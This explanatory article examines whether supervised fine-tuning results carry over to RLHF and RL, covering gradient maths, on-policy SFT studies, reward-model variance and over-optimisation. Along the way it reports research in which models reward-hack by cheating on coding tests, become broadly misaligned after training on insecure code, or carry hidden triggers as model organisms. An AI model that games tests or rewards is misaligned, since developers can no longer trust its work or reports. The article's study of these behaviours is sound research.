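# When findings from supervised fine-tuning carry over to RLHF, and how stable benchmark results are

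## Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and what it means for a finding to transfer

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training a language model after it has learned to predict text. In SFT, developers supply example responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. In RLHF, the model writes its own responses, and training reinforces the ones that score well with a second model, which predicts what people prefer. SFT is cheaper and easier to control, so researchers often run an experiment with SFT and draw conclusions about models trained with reinforcement learning (RL).

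Findings from SFT can fail to transfer to RL. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used SFT to teach two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, to write insecure code. Both became broadly misaligned, meaning they misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. When the same two models instead learned through RL to cheat on coding tasks, they cheated often but showed essentially no wider misbehaviour.

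Those two experiments differed in the bad behaviour as well as the training method. The behaviour was insecure code under SFT and cheating under RL, and the RL scores came from automatic tests, with no human preferences involved. To judge whether a finding transfers from SFT to RLHF, one has to know what each method consists of and exactly what the finding claims.

### From pretraining to RLHF

Every model in this field starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a base model that responds to the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals.

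The next stage, SFT, still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses, and usually only the response counts towards the loss. After SFT, a model answers the question about France. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, used only about 10,000 examples for this stage.

Developers then build the reward model. People compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a model, usually starting from the SFT model, that gives each response a score r. The standard method assumes that people prefer response A to response B with probability e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which depends only on the difference between the two scores. InstructGPT's reward model used comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

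In the last stage, the developers train the SFT model using the reward model. The policy (the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses) samples responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated policy then samples again. A KL penalty usually limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. Researchers call this training on-policy because the policy learns from its own samples, while SFT on text from people or another model is off-policy.

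An RLHF model is therefore an SFT model with further training. In a stand-in experiment, the researcher instead takes a model, often a released one that has already been through post-training, and adds more SFT where a developer would have added more RL. For example, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b were finished models before Yudelson and Ivanov trained them further.

Recipes have also grown longer since 2022. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open recipe with about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and then a small RL run on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1's developers used SFT, then RL, then SFT and RL again. "After SFT" can therefore refer to quite different points in a model's training.

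### Verifiable rewards and direct preference optimisation

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the sampling loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is typically a set of unit tests. This removes the risk that a reward model mispredicts human preferences, but a model can still pass the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For tasks that no simple program can check, some developers use a language model to grade the responses instead. Much recent evidence about "RL" comes from RLVR or model graders, and it applies to RLHF only to the extent that the source of the reward doesn't matter.

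Direct preference optimisation (DPO) departs from RLHF in the opposite way, keeping the human comparisons but dropping the separate reward model and the sampling. For each response, DPO computes an implicit reward, β log(π / π₀), where π is the probability of the response under the current policy, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. The update widens the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. In theory this solves the same problem as RLHF, but the responses in the pairs often come from earlier or other models. The policy then never learns from responses it generates during training, unless the developer uses an online variant of DPO that samples fresh pairs.

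| Method | Source of the responses | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model, as a rule | The response itself, as text to imitate |
| DPO | Often earlier or other models | Which of two responses people preferred |
| RLHF | The model in training | The score from a reward model |
| RLVR | The model in training | The result of an automatic check |

RLHF uses both preference data and a sampling loop. DPO uses only the preference data and RLVR uses only the sampling loop, so a finding about either method is evidence about only one of these two parts of RLHF.

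### Why researchers use SFT as a stand-in

The most obvious reason is cost. Lambert reproduces figures from the developers of Olmo 3, a fully open model, for training at the 32-billion-parameter scale. One SFT run took 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,000 GPU-hours. The developers later continued their best RL run, which used verifiable rewards, for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which added about 113,000 GPU-hours. RLHF also requires paying for human comparisons, and Lambert mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Few academic groups can pay for that once, let alone for every condition of an experiment.

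SFT also gives the researcher control over what the model learns. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model on mathematics problems to put its final answers in a box, then tested whether the habit spread to other questions. One version of the data contained only worked solutions. A second added a sentence stating the rule before each response. A third kept that sentence but left the boxed answer out of the loss, and a fourth replaced the sentence with a neutral one. They could vary one element at a time because they controlled the whole training text. In RL, a researcher chooses the prompts and the scoring rule, but what gets reinforced depends on what the model happens to try.

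That dependence is the third reason. RL can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), RL might lift a model from solving 10% of its problems to solving 80%, whereas a model that solves none gets a reward of zero every time and has nothing to learn from. Lambert reports that many developers therefore sample perhaps 16 responses to each prompt before training and keep only the problems that the model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

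The obstacle is more serious for research on bad behaviour, because the behaviour may be very rare at the start. If a model cheats once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 responses to one prompt contains any cheating about 0.16% of the time. Anthropic reportedly had great trouble getting its Claude models to discover reward hacks without help. With SFT, the model doesn't have to discover the cheating, because the researcher writes it into the examples.

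Each of these conveniences leaves out part of the process that the experiment is meant to represent. A researcher who writes the examples may teach a behaviour that RL would never have found, or a cruder version than RL would have settled on. De la Fuente and Conmy are careful to limit their claims to SFT rather than post-training as a whole, but many readers and some authors are less careful with similar results.

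### Three inferences that need different kinds of transfer

Many SFT experiments support a causal claim that training on X produces Y. For example, *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* introduces School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of toy conversations in which an assistant exploits the evaluation method, and uses SFT on it to test whether broader misalignment follows. The motivation comes largely from RL, where models have learned such exploits in real training. The claim transfers only if Y also appears when a model learns X through RL, and X is the same thing in both cases. That is hard to arrange because SFT gives the model ready-made exploits, while RL strengthens whichever ones the model discovers.

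The same study points out a case where findings from SFT don't need to transfer. A developer may train a model on the outputs of another model, which is called distillation, and that other model may already be a reward hacker. SFT is then the actual training process, so an SFT experiment is direct evidence about it.

Developers choosing between recipes infer instead that one recipe is better than another. Suppose two datasets yield SFT models that score 60 and 55 on a mathematics test, and the developer wants to run the expensive RL stage only from the better model. That is sound if the model that leads after SFT still leads after RL. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because Lambert notes that later stages can make up for some of the noise in SFT data. SFT is used here as the stage before RL, not as a stand-in for it, so objections to using SFT as a stand-in may not apply to this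 inference, and objections to this inference may not apply to that use.

A finding can also be a claim that a remedy or a detector works. *Steering RL Training* observes that some remedies had shown promise during SFT, but that researchers had done less work on interventions during RL. One such remedy is preventative steering, in which the researcher finds a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to an unwanted trait and adds it during training, so that the model itself has to shift less in that direction to fit the data. Researchers often test detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. If SFT introduced the flaw, the detector may be picking up traces of the SFT that a flaw arising through RL might not leave.

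*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of both methods, rewrites the SFT objective as a special case of the RL objective and concludes that techniques for one may well work for the other. This is a good reason to try an SFT remedy under RL, but it cannot show that the remedy will keep working there. The target text in SFT stays the same whatever the remedy does, whereas an RL policy keeps sampling and may find another way to earn the same reward if the remedy blocks the first.

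### Direction, size and ranking

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are harmful, that SFT on some dataset raises this to 25%, and that the corresponding RL raises it to 8%. The effect is in the same direction under both methods but smaller under RL. If the rate stayed at 5% after RL, the effect would have disappeared, and if it fell to 2%, the effect would have reversed. People tend to report both of these outcomes as "it did not transfer", but a reversal is much stronger evidence that the methods differ, while an apparent disappearance may only mean that the experiment was too small to detect the effect.

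Agreement in ranking means that several options keep the same order under both methods. For example, a model might score 50 on a test before training. Recipe A raises the score to 60 under SFT and 70 under RL, while recipe B raises it to 55 under SFT and 74 under RL. Both recipes help under both methods, so the direction carries over, but someone who chose by the SFT scores would pick the worse recipe for RL. Statisticians call it an interaction when the size of an effect depends on another factor, here the training method. An interaction that shrinks every gain by the same proportion, even to a tenth, leaves the ranking unchanged.

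How closely results from supervised fine-tuning and RLHF need to agree depends on the decision. To support the claim that reward hacking can cause broad misalignment, only the direction of the effect has to carry over. Deciding how much effort to spend on preventing it requires a rough estimate of the effect's size. Choosing between datasets requires only that their ranking carry over. A remedy has to reduce the bad behaviour to a tolerable level, so a small benefit under RL may not be enough. A detector has to score flawed models above clean ones, which requires only the ranking to carry over, but if it raises an alarm at a fixed threshold, the size of the scores has to carry over too.

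### The scores behind the comparison

Most of these comparisons rely on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, such as competition problems with known solutions, and a rule for scoring the answers. A difference between two benchmark scores may be due to the training method or to chance.

Some of the randomness in a score comes from the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the training data. The same recipe with a new seed gives a somewhat different model, and the run-to-run spread is how much the score varies as a result. Repeating the test on one finished model captures only the randomness of the test, not this spread. De la Fuente and Conmy trained with three seeds in their toy experiments and reported the standard deviation across them. According to Lambert, developers of commercial models run several seeds and keep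 the best result. That makes sense for a product, but it is unfair to compare the best of five runs of one method with a single run of another.

For open-ended behaviour there is often no known answer to check against, so researchers use a judge model, a language model instructed to grade responses. De la Fuente and Conmy had GPT-4.1 rate each response from 0 to 5 for concern about animal welfare. Judges make mistakes, and they may make more of them on one training method than on the other. Yudelson and Ivanov mention that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had found earlier judges marking gibberish and evasive answers from open models as misaligned. If one training method produces more gibberish than the other, such a judge's scores will show a difference in misalignment where there is none. A related problem arises when a similar model supplies the reward during training and the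 grade afterwards, since a policy trained to score well with the first will probably score well with the second.

Test-set contamination means that the training data contains material from a benchmark, so a model can score well by recall. It often happens by accident, when developers collect text from websites that list the benchmark questions. The usual check is a search for overlapping strings. Tülu 3 looked for runs of eight words or word pieces that a training prompt shared with a test prompt, and found that NuminaMath, a popular training set, overlapped with the MATH benchmark. Such a search misses questions that were reworded or given new numbers, and outsiders cannot run it when the training data is private. They can instead write slightly altered versions of the test questions and see whether the score drops. A large drop suggests contamination, though it could also mean that the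 model had trained on one question format and did badly on another.

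## How the two training methods change a model

SFT and RL both change a model in small steps. At each step the training program computes a gradient, written ∇, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would most increase some quantity, and moves the weights that way. In SFT the quantity is the average log-probability of the example responses. Most RL on language models uses a policy gradient, which has nearly the same form. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, the two gradients are:

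- SFT gradient: the mean of ∇ log π(y|x) over a fixed dataset of prompts and responses
- Policy gradient: the mean of A(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) over responses that the model has just sampled

The extra factor A(x, y) is the advantage, which measures how far a response's reward is above or below the model's average for that prompt. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, estimates it by sampling a group of responses to each prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from each reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out two remaining differences between the methods. Their responses come from different sources, and RL also lowers the probability of below-average responses, whereas SFT only raises the probability of the responses in its data.

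### A behaviour that starts out rare

Suppose a model cheats on a coding task once in a thousand attempts, and we treat cheating as a single yes-or-no choice with probability p = 0.001. The weights control this choice through its logit, z = log(p / (1 − p)), which is about −6.9 here. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, so one SFT example of cheating raises the logit by 0.999 times the learning rate, close to the maximum of 1 times the learning rate.

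If RL gives a reward of 1 for cheating and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is p, and its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p), or about 0.000999. This expected gradient is a thousand times smaller than in SFT, because only one sample in a thousand contains the behaviour.

The push toward cheating is also very uneven. A group of 8 samples contains at least one case of cheating with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of groups, every advantage is zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the push in the rare groups that contain cheating, but the average push across all groups is still only about 0.0026.

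The quantity p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the model's rewards on it have a small standard deviation. This includes prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds and prompts on which it nearly always fails. The result also holds for PPO, an older algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. Optimisers that rescale each update don't solve the problem, because they rescale the whole batch's update and the prompt's share of that update stays negligible.

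The gap between RL and SFT narrows as the behaviour becomes more common. At p = 0.5, the SFT push is 0.5 and the expected policy-gradient push is 0.25. But with small steps of equal size, RL would need about 130 times as many steps as SFT to get from 0.001 to 0.5, nearly all of them while the behaviour is still rare. Meanwhile, RLHF would keep changing the model in other ways that affect its reward, since a reward model gives different scores even to responses that contain no cheating.

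### The optimum under a KL penalty

RLHF usually maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and E is an average over responses from the trained model π. KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same responses, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse.

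With the penalty, the optimum has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substitute it into J. The π₀ terms cancel and leave

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

The last term doesn't depend on π, and KL(π‖π*) is zero at π = π* and positive everywhere else, so π* is the unique maximizer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof. Physicists call π* the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered a result that control theorists already knew.

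For the cheating example, the formula multiplies the starting odds by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, and the probability of cheating at the optimum is about 0.96. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is only 7.4, and the probability is about 0.007. Cheating becomes more likely than not once β falls below about 0.145. SFT has no equivalent setting, so if every example contains cheating, the optimum is a model that always cheats. A real RL run may stop far short of its optimum because the initial push toward cheating is so small.

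The formula also implies that two responses with the same reward keep their original probability ratio, which matters for experiments that use SFT as a stand-in for RLHF. Suppose that when the model cheats, it does so silently nine times out of ten and boasts about it the tenth time. If the reward depends only on the cheating, the ratio at the optimum is still nine to one. SFT on examples that all boast would teach the model to boast as well as to cheat. If boasting then led to wider bad behaviour, the experimenter might blame the cheating.

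SFT also minimises a KL divergence, but in the opposite direction from RLHF. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the SFT loss equals KL(π_data‖π) plus a constant, where π_data is the distribution that produced the examples. SFT therefore averages over the data, whereas RL averages over the model's own responses. If the examples came from π*, the RLHF optimum, both methods would have the same optimum, as long as the model could represent it. Ordinary SFT data comes from people or other models, so there is no reason to expect the optima to match.

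### When SFT and RL take the same step

For a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, there is a closer connection. Let s be the model's success rate on a prompt. Failed responses contribute nothing to the sum, so

Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y) = s × (the mean of ∇ log π(y) over the model's successful responses)

The left side is the expected policy gradient, and the part in brackets is the SFT gradient on the model's own successes. One step of either method moves the weights in the same direction, but the policy gradient step is s times as long as the SFT step. In the cheating example, s is 0.001 and the SFT push is 0.999, and their product is the 0.000999 found above.

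Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for any non-negative reward, in which each response counts in proportion to its reward. Subtracting the average reward to get an advantage changes the noise in the update but not its expected direction.

To imitate RL, filtered SFT has to weight each prompt by s, the model's success rate on it. In the policy gradient, a prompt that the model solves half the time gets fifty times the weight of one it solves 1% of the time. Filtered SFT reproduces those weights if the researcher draws the same number of samples for every prompt and keeps all the successes. Many pipelines keep only one success per prompt, which gives hard prompts much more weight than this policy gradient would. Even with the right weights, filtered SFT matches RL for only one step unless the researcher draws fresh samples after each update.

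A finding from SFT should carry over best to RL when SFT uses responses that the model sampled itself and that the RL reward would have favoured, with fresh samples drawn as the model changes. The two methods then make nearly the same updates, so their side effects should be similar too. For RLHF, the trained behaviour also has to earn enough extra reward, relative to the KL penalty coefficient β, to become common.

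SFT findings are least likely to carry over to RLHF when the training text is something the model would almost never write. Such an experiment can still show what happens once a model has learned a behaviour in that form, but it is poor evidence about what a model would learn from RL.

When an effect fails to appear under RL, researchers should check whether the model learned the behaviour. In Yudelson and Ivanov's RL runs, the models cheated often but showed no wider misalignment, so the difficulty of discovering a rare behaviour can't explain the missing effect.

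### Experiments that change the source of the data

By the identity above, SFT should behave much like RL if its data comes from the current model. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The aim was to shorten their reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy. At each step, the model answered each question several times, an automatic check kept the correct answers of at most 3,500 tokens, and the model trained on those with an ordinary SFT loss.

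The smaller model's average response fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, and its accuracy across five benchmarks went from 59.0% to 59.9%. ThinkPrune, a GRPO-based method with the same kind of reward, reached 56.8% with 2,806 tokens. Removing most of the RL components therefore did not worsen results on this task.

Zhao and colleagues then made the data slightly stale. The 7-billion-parameter model generated enough data for 50 steps at once, rather than sampling afresh at every step, then trained on it and repeated this seven times. The filter was the same and the responses still came from the model, but on the MATH-500 benchmark its responses became only modestly shorter and its accuracy fell substantially.

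Sampling at a lower temperature, which makes likely words even more likely, also damaged the smaller model because the samples no longer followed its actual distribution. The loss still mattered. Training collapsed after about 250 steps when the researchers divided each response's loss by that response's length, but remained stable when they divided by the length of the longest response in the batch.

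Chen and colleagues studied forgetting, the loss of abilities outside the training task. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, using an automatic check as the RL reward. Their SFT data came from either a much larger Llama model or the starting model, and they kept only correct responses from both. After SFT on general-knowledge questions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost an average of 28.9 percentage points on other tasks when trained on the larger model's data and 34.6 points when trained on its own. It lost 0.3 points when trained on the same questions with GRPO, an RL method.

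So training on a model's own samples isn't enough if they all date from before SFT began. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models generate new data at the start of each pass, SFT caused little or no forgetting and reached about the same accuracy as SFT on the larger model's data, or better. This result is more encouraging for slightly stale data than that of Zhao and colleagues, but Chen and colleagues tracked damage to other abilities, while Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on the training task under heavy pressure to shorten responses. How often an SFT stand-in needs fresh samples probably depends on which outcome the researcher cares about.

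In the same experiments, the source of the data determined how much a model forgot, but the choice of RL algorithm had a large effect on how much it learned. This qualifies the idea that the data matters more than the loss. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm that uses the raw reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 60.4 points on the arithmetic puzzles with GRPO and only 7.5 with REINFORCE, and neither caused any forgetting. With SFT, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzles but lost 36.4 on other tasks. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following.

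Outside data probably does more damage partly because it contains tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that the derivative of −log p grows as 1/p when p approaches zero. The size of the gradient on a token's logit can't exceed 1, as in the cheating example, but it is close to 1 for improbable tokens. They also found that a small number of outlying tokens accounts for most of the measured difference between a model's own responses and other people's. SFT on outside text therefore makes its strongest corrections where that text differs from what the model would usually write.

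If this is right, rewriting outside data in the model's own style should help, and Karan, Chen and Du (2026) found in *Finetuning with Sampling* that it does. They show the model an expert solution and ask it to write a solution in its own words. They then repeatedly cut the draft at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest, using a rule that favours versions the model would be more likely to produce unaided. Finally, they train the model on the finished drafts with ordinary SFT.

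A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 31.5% on hard mathematics problems before training. SFT on the original expert solutions lowered this to 24.3%, GRPO with an answer check raised it to 45.7%, and SFT on the rewritten solutions raised it to 49.5%. Training on the rewritten data also barely changed the average score on three unrelated tests, which went from 42.2% to 42.0%. The rewriting has to suit the model being trained. Karan and colleagues found that Qwen did worse than every baseline when trained on solutions rewritten for Olmo, another model. The method also did not always prevent forgetting. When it was used to train a larger Qwen model on medical questions, the model's average on other tests fell from 59.7% to 51.6%.

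SFT on data that matches the model's style has side effects closer to those of RL, but it can teach the model to solve problems that it would never have solved by sampling. This is useful to a developer. For a researcher who wants to predict the effects of RL, however, matching the style doesn't make the experiment a realistic test of which solutions the model would discover during RL.

All these studies used automatic checks. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) used human preference data to train small Pythia models to write summaries with DPO. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs from an existing dataset of human comparisons beat human-written summaries 49.7% of the time, with GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers then sampled 25 new summaries per prompt from the SFT model, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and used the best and worst as the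 training pair. With the same loss and number of steps, the win rate rose to 56.1%. Both figures are averages over three seeds.

The new data differed in its labels as well as its responses, because a reward model ranked the responses instead of people. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that on-policy samples are not valuable in themselves. It proves that the two approaches have the same optimum under idealised conditions, the most important being that the policy and the reward model can express the same set of reward functions. Its preferred explanation for the gap is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Consistent with this explanation, the gap nearly disappeared for two-word summaries, where the scores were 21.9% and 23.2%. The advantage of sampling from the model in RLHF may therefore depend on having a good judge for the samples.

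### RL's Razor and its exceptions

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed an explanation, which they call RL's Razor, for why RL causes less forgetting. Many different policies can solve a new task, and RL tends to find one close to the starting model in KL distance, while the policy SFT finds depends on its training data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The RL runs used GRPO with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty, and the SFT solutions for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1. Because the learning rate and other settings affect forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and forgetting. At the same accuracy on the new task, RL preserved performance on six older benchmarks much better than SFT.

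SFT and RL differ in whether they train on the model's own samples and whether they use negative examples. All four combinations were tested on the science questions to find out which difference was responsible. GRPO trains on the model's own samples and makes the incorrect ones less likely. A variant trained only on the model's own correct samples behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that also makes incorrect responses less likely but takes all its responses from other sources, behaved much like SFT. On-policy data was therefore the important factor, and the negative examples mattered little.

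Further tests used a toy problem in which a small network learned to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so there were many equally good solutions. Forgetting on a second task, recognising clothing, followed a single curve when plotted against KL(π₀‖π), the distance from the starting model measured on the new task. This curve explained 96% of the variance in forgetting across both training methods, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%.

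The researchers also calculated the correct labelling closest to the starting model and used it for SFT. Training on this labelling caused even less forgetting than RL. This is strong evidence that, at least in the toy problem, the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm used to train it.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated policy-gradient steps with a 0/1 reward lead to the successful policy closest to the starting model. Each step amounts to keeping the model's successful responses and moving the model towards them. Of all the distributions that always succeed, those filtered responses have the smallest KL distance from the current model. However, the proof requires a condition on the set of possible policies that neural networks generally don't meet.

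The argument is also weaker for RLHF than for RLVR. An answer check gives many correct responses the same reward, so training can converge on whichever are closest to the starting model. A reward model gives them slightly different scores, so without a KL penalty, training favours moving the policy further towards the highest-scoring response, even where the scores are wrong.

The KL rule predicts forgetting less accurately in language models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model runs, KL distance explained 71% of the variance in forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, or about 27% of the variance. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on general knowledge, the KL distance was 3.0 with the model's own initial samples and 9.2 with the larger model's responses, but the model lost more on other tasks with its own samples (14.0 points against 11.9).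 RL had the smallest KL distances and the least forgetting, so the rule separated RL from SFT, but it did not reliably rank SFT datasets.

Nie (2026) offers a different account in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*. A state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. SFT trains a model on states from a dataset, whereas RL trains it on states it reaches by itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. Nie compared several methods on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, using school mathematics as the target task and an exact-answer reward for RL. One SFT run was deliberately harsh, with a high learning rate and five passes through the data. Nie then used the model damaged by this run as a teacher. A student model began each response, the teacher wrote a short continuation, and the student trained on that continuation.

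| Training in Nie's experiment | Mathematics score | Share of other abilities retained | Drift from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | – | – |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 100% | 0.0096 |
| Harsh SFT | 42.0% | 83% | 0.0109 |
| Student of the harsh SFT model | 46.6% | 95% | 0.0109 |
| RL | 47.2% | 99% | 0.0110 |

The harsh SFT model, its student and the RL model had drifted almost equally far, but they kept very different shares of their other abilities. This doesn't directly contradict RL's Razor, because Nie measures drift by comparing the words in the models' responses, not by KL distance. But the result does show that a rough measure of how much a model's output has changed can miss most of the damage to its other abilities.

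The student also did better than its teacher on every test, which fits the idea that training on the student's own states protected it. But mild SFT on ordinary data improved mathematics more than RL did without lowering other scores, so outside data is not harmful in itself. The form of the training signal also mattered. When the student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for only the next token, still on its own states, its mathematics score fell to 4%.

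## What a learned reward model adds

SFT trains a model to imitate examples, so a habit found in 8% of them should appear in roughly 8% of the model's responses. RLHF instead trains a reward model on human comparisons, then trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot with RLHF on data in which about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After RLHF, about half of the chatbot's responses were lists.

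A small bias in the reward model can raise the probability of a list from 8% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 11.5. At the RLHF optimum, a reward advantage of Δr multiplies the odds by exp(Δr/β), where β is the KL penalty coefficient. Eisenstein and colleagues used β = 0.05 here, so an advantage of 0.05 × log 11.5, or about 0.12, is enough. A reward model with that bias predicts that people would choose the list 53% of the time, other things being equal. Few developers would notice such a bias by checking the reward model's accuracy.

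### The pairwise loss

Developers fit the reward model to pairs in which a person preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻ for a prompt x. The usual loss is the negative log of the probability that the preference formula given earlier, known as the Bradley-Terry model, assigns to that choice:

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

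A learned reward model can introduce errors. People sometimes pick the worse response, especially when they are in a hurry, and the model is trained on their mistakes as well as their sound judgements. The labels also don't record why people preferred a response, so if better summaries tend to be longer, the model can lower its loss by rewarding length. RL may then produce long summaries that are no better.

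The loss also leaves some of the reward function undetermined. Adding the same constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss, which depends only on differences between scores. This is harmless with a single reward model, since the constant cancels when the RL algorithm subtracts the average reward. A more serious problem is that the data barely constrain the scores of responses unlike any in the comparisons, and RL can move the policy towards these responses.

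### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much those unconstrained scores depend on chance. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times with different seeds. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on new comparisons from the same source as the training data. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on a summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models agreed much less on the best of many samples. Given 16 summaries of the same post, two of these models from different pretraining runs picked the same one 40% of the time, while two from the same run did so 57% of the time. With 64 summaries, the figures fell to 26% and 43%.

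The reward model that picked the winning summaries also scored them higher than other reward models did. The best of 64 summaries averaged 2.88 under that model, 2.63 under models that shared its pretraining run, and 2.35 under the rest. Part of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to one reward model.

The same thing happened during RLHF. As training went on, the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak. To see whether the policies were really improving, Eisenstein and colleagues scored them with a larger reward model that had played no part in their training. These are its scores for the chatbot task:

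| KL coefficient β | Trained against one 220M reward model | Trained against the average of five 220M models | Trained against one 3B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.75 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 1.22 | 2.32 |

With one small reward model, weakening the penalty helped at first and then did serious damage. Averaging five reward models with different pretraining seeds delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, and all five rewarded some of the same habits. Policies trained against the average still wrote far too many lists, and their summaries doubled in length on the summarisation task.

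Even these scores may be too high, because the larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones. Evaluations by PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more cases in which further RLHF made the responses worse.

T5 is small by current standards, and the exact figures may not hold for newer reward models. But the results suggest a problem for any experiment that compares SFT with a single RLHF run, because the outcome may depend on which reward model the researcher happened to train, as well as on the policy's seed.

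### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Measuring this with human labels would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs labelled by the gold model, then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

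They did this in two ways. One was RL with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an untouched model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n requires no policy training, so it is a tempting substitute for RL, and some developers also use it to choose examples for SFT. Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting model. The gold score, measured relative to the starting model, followed a different formula for each method:

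- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- RL: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for RL. The gain falls to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance for RL.

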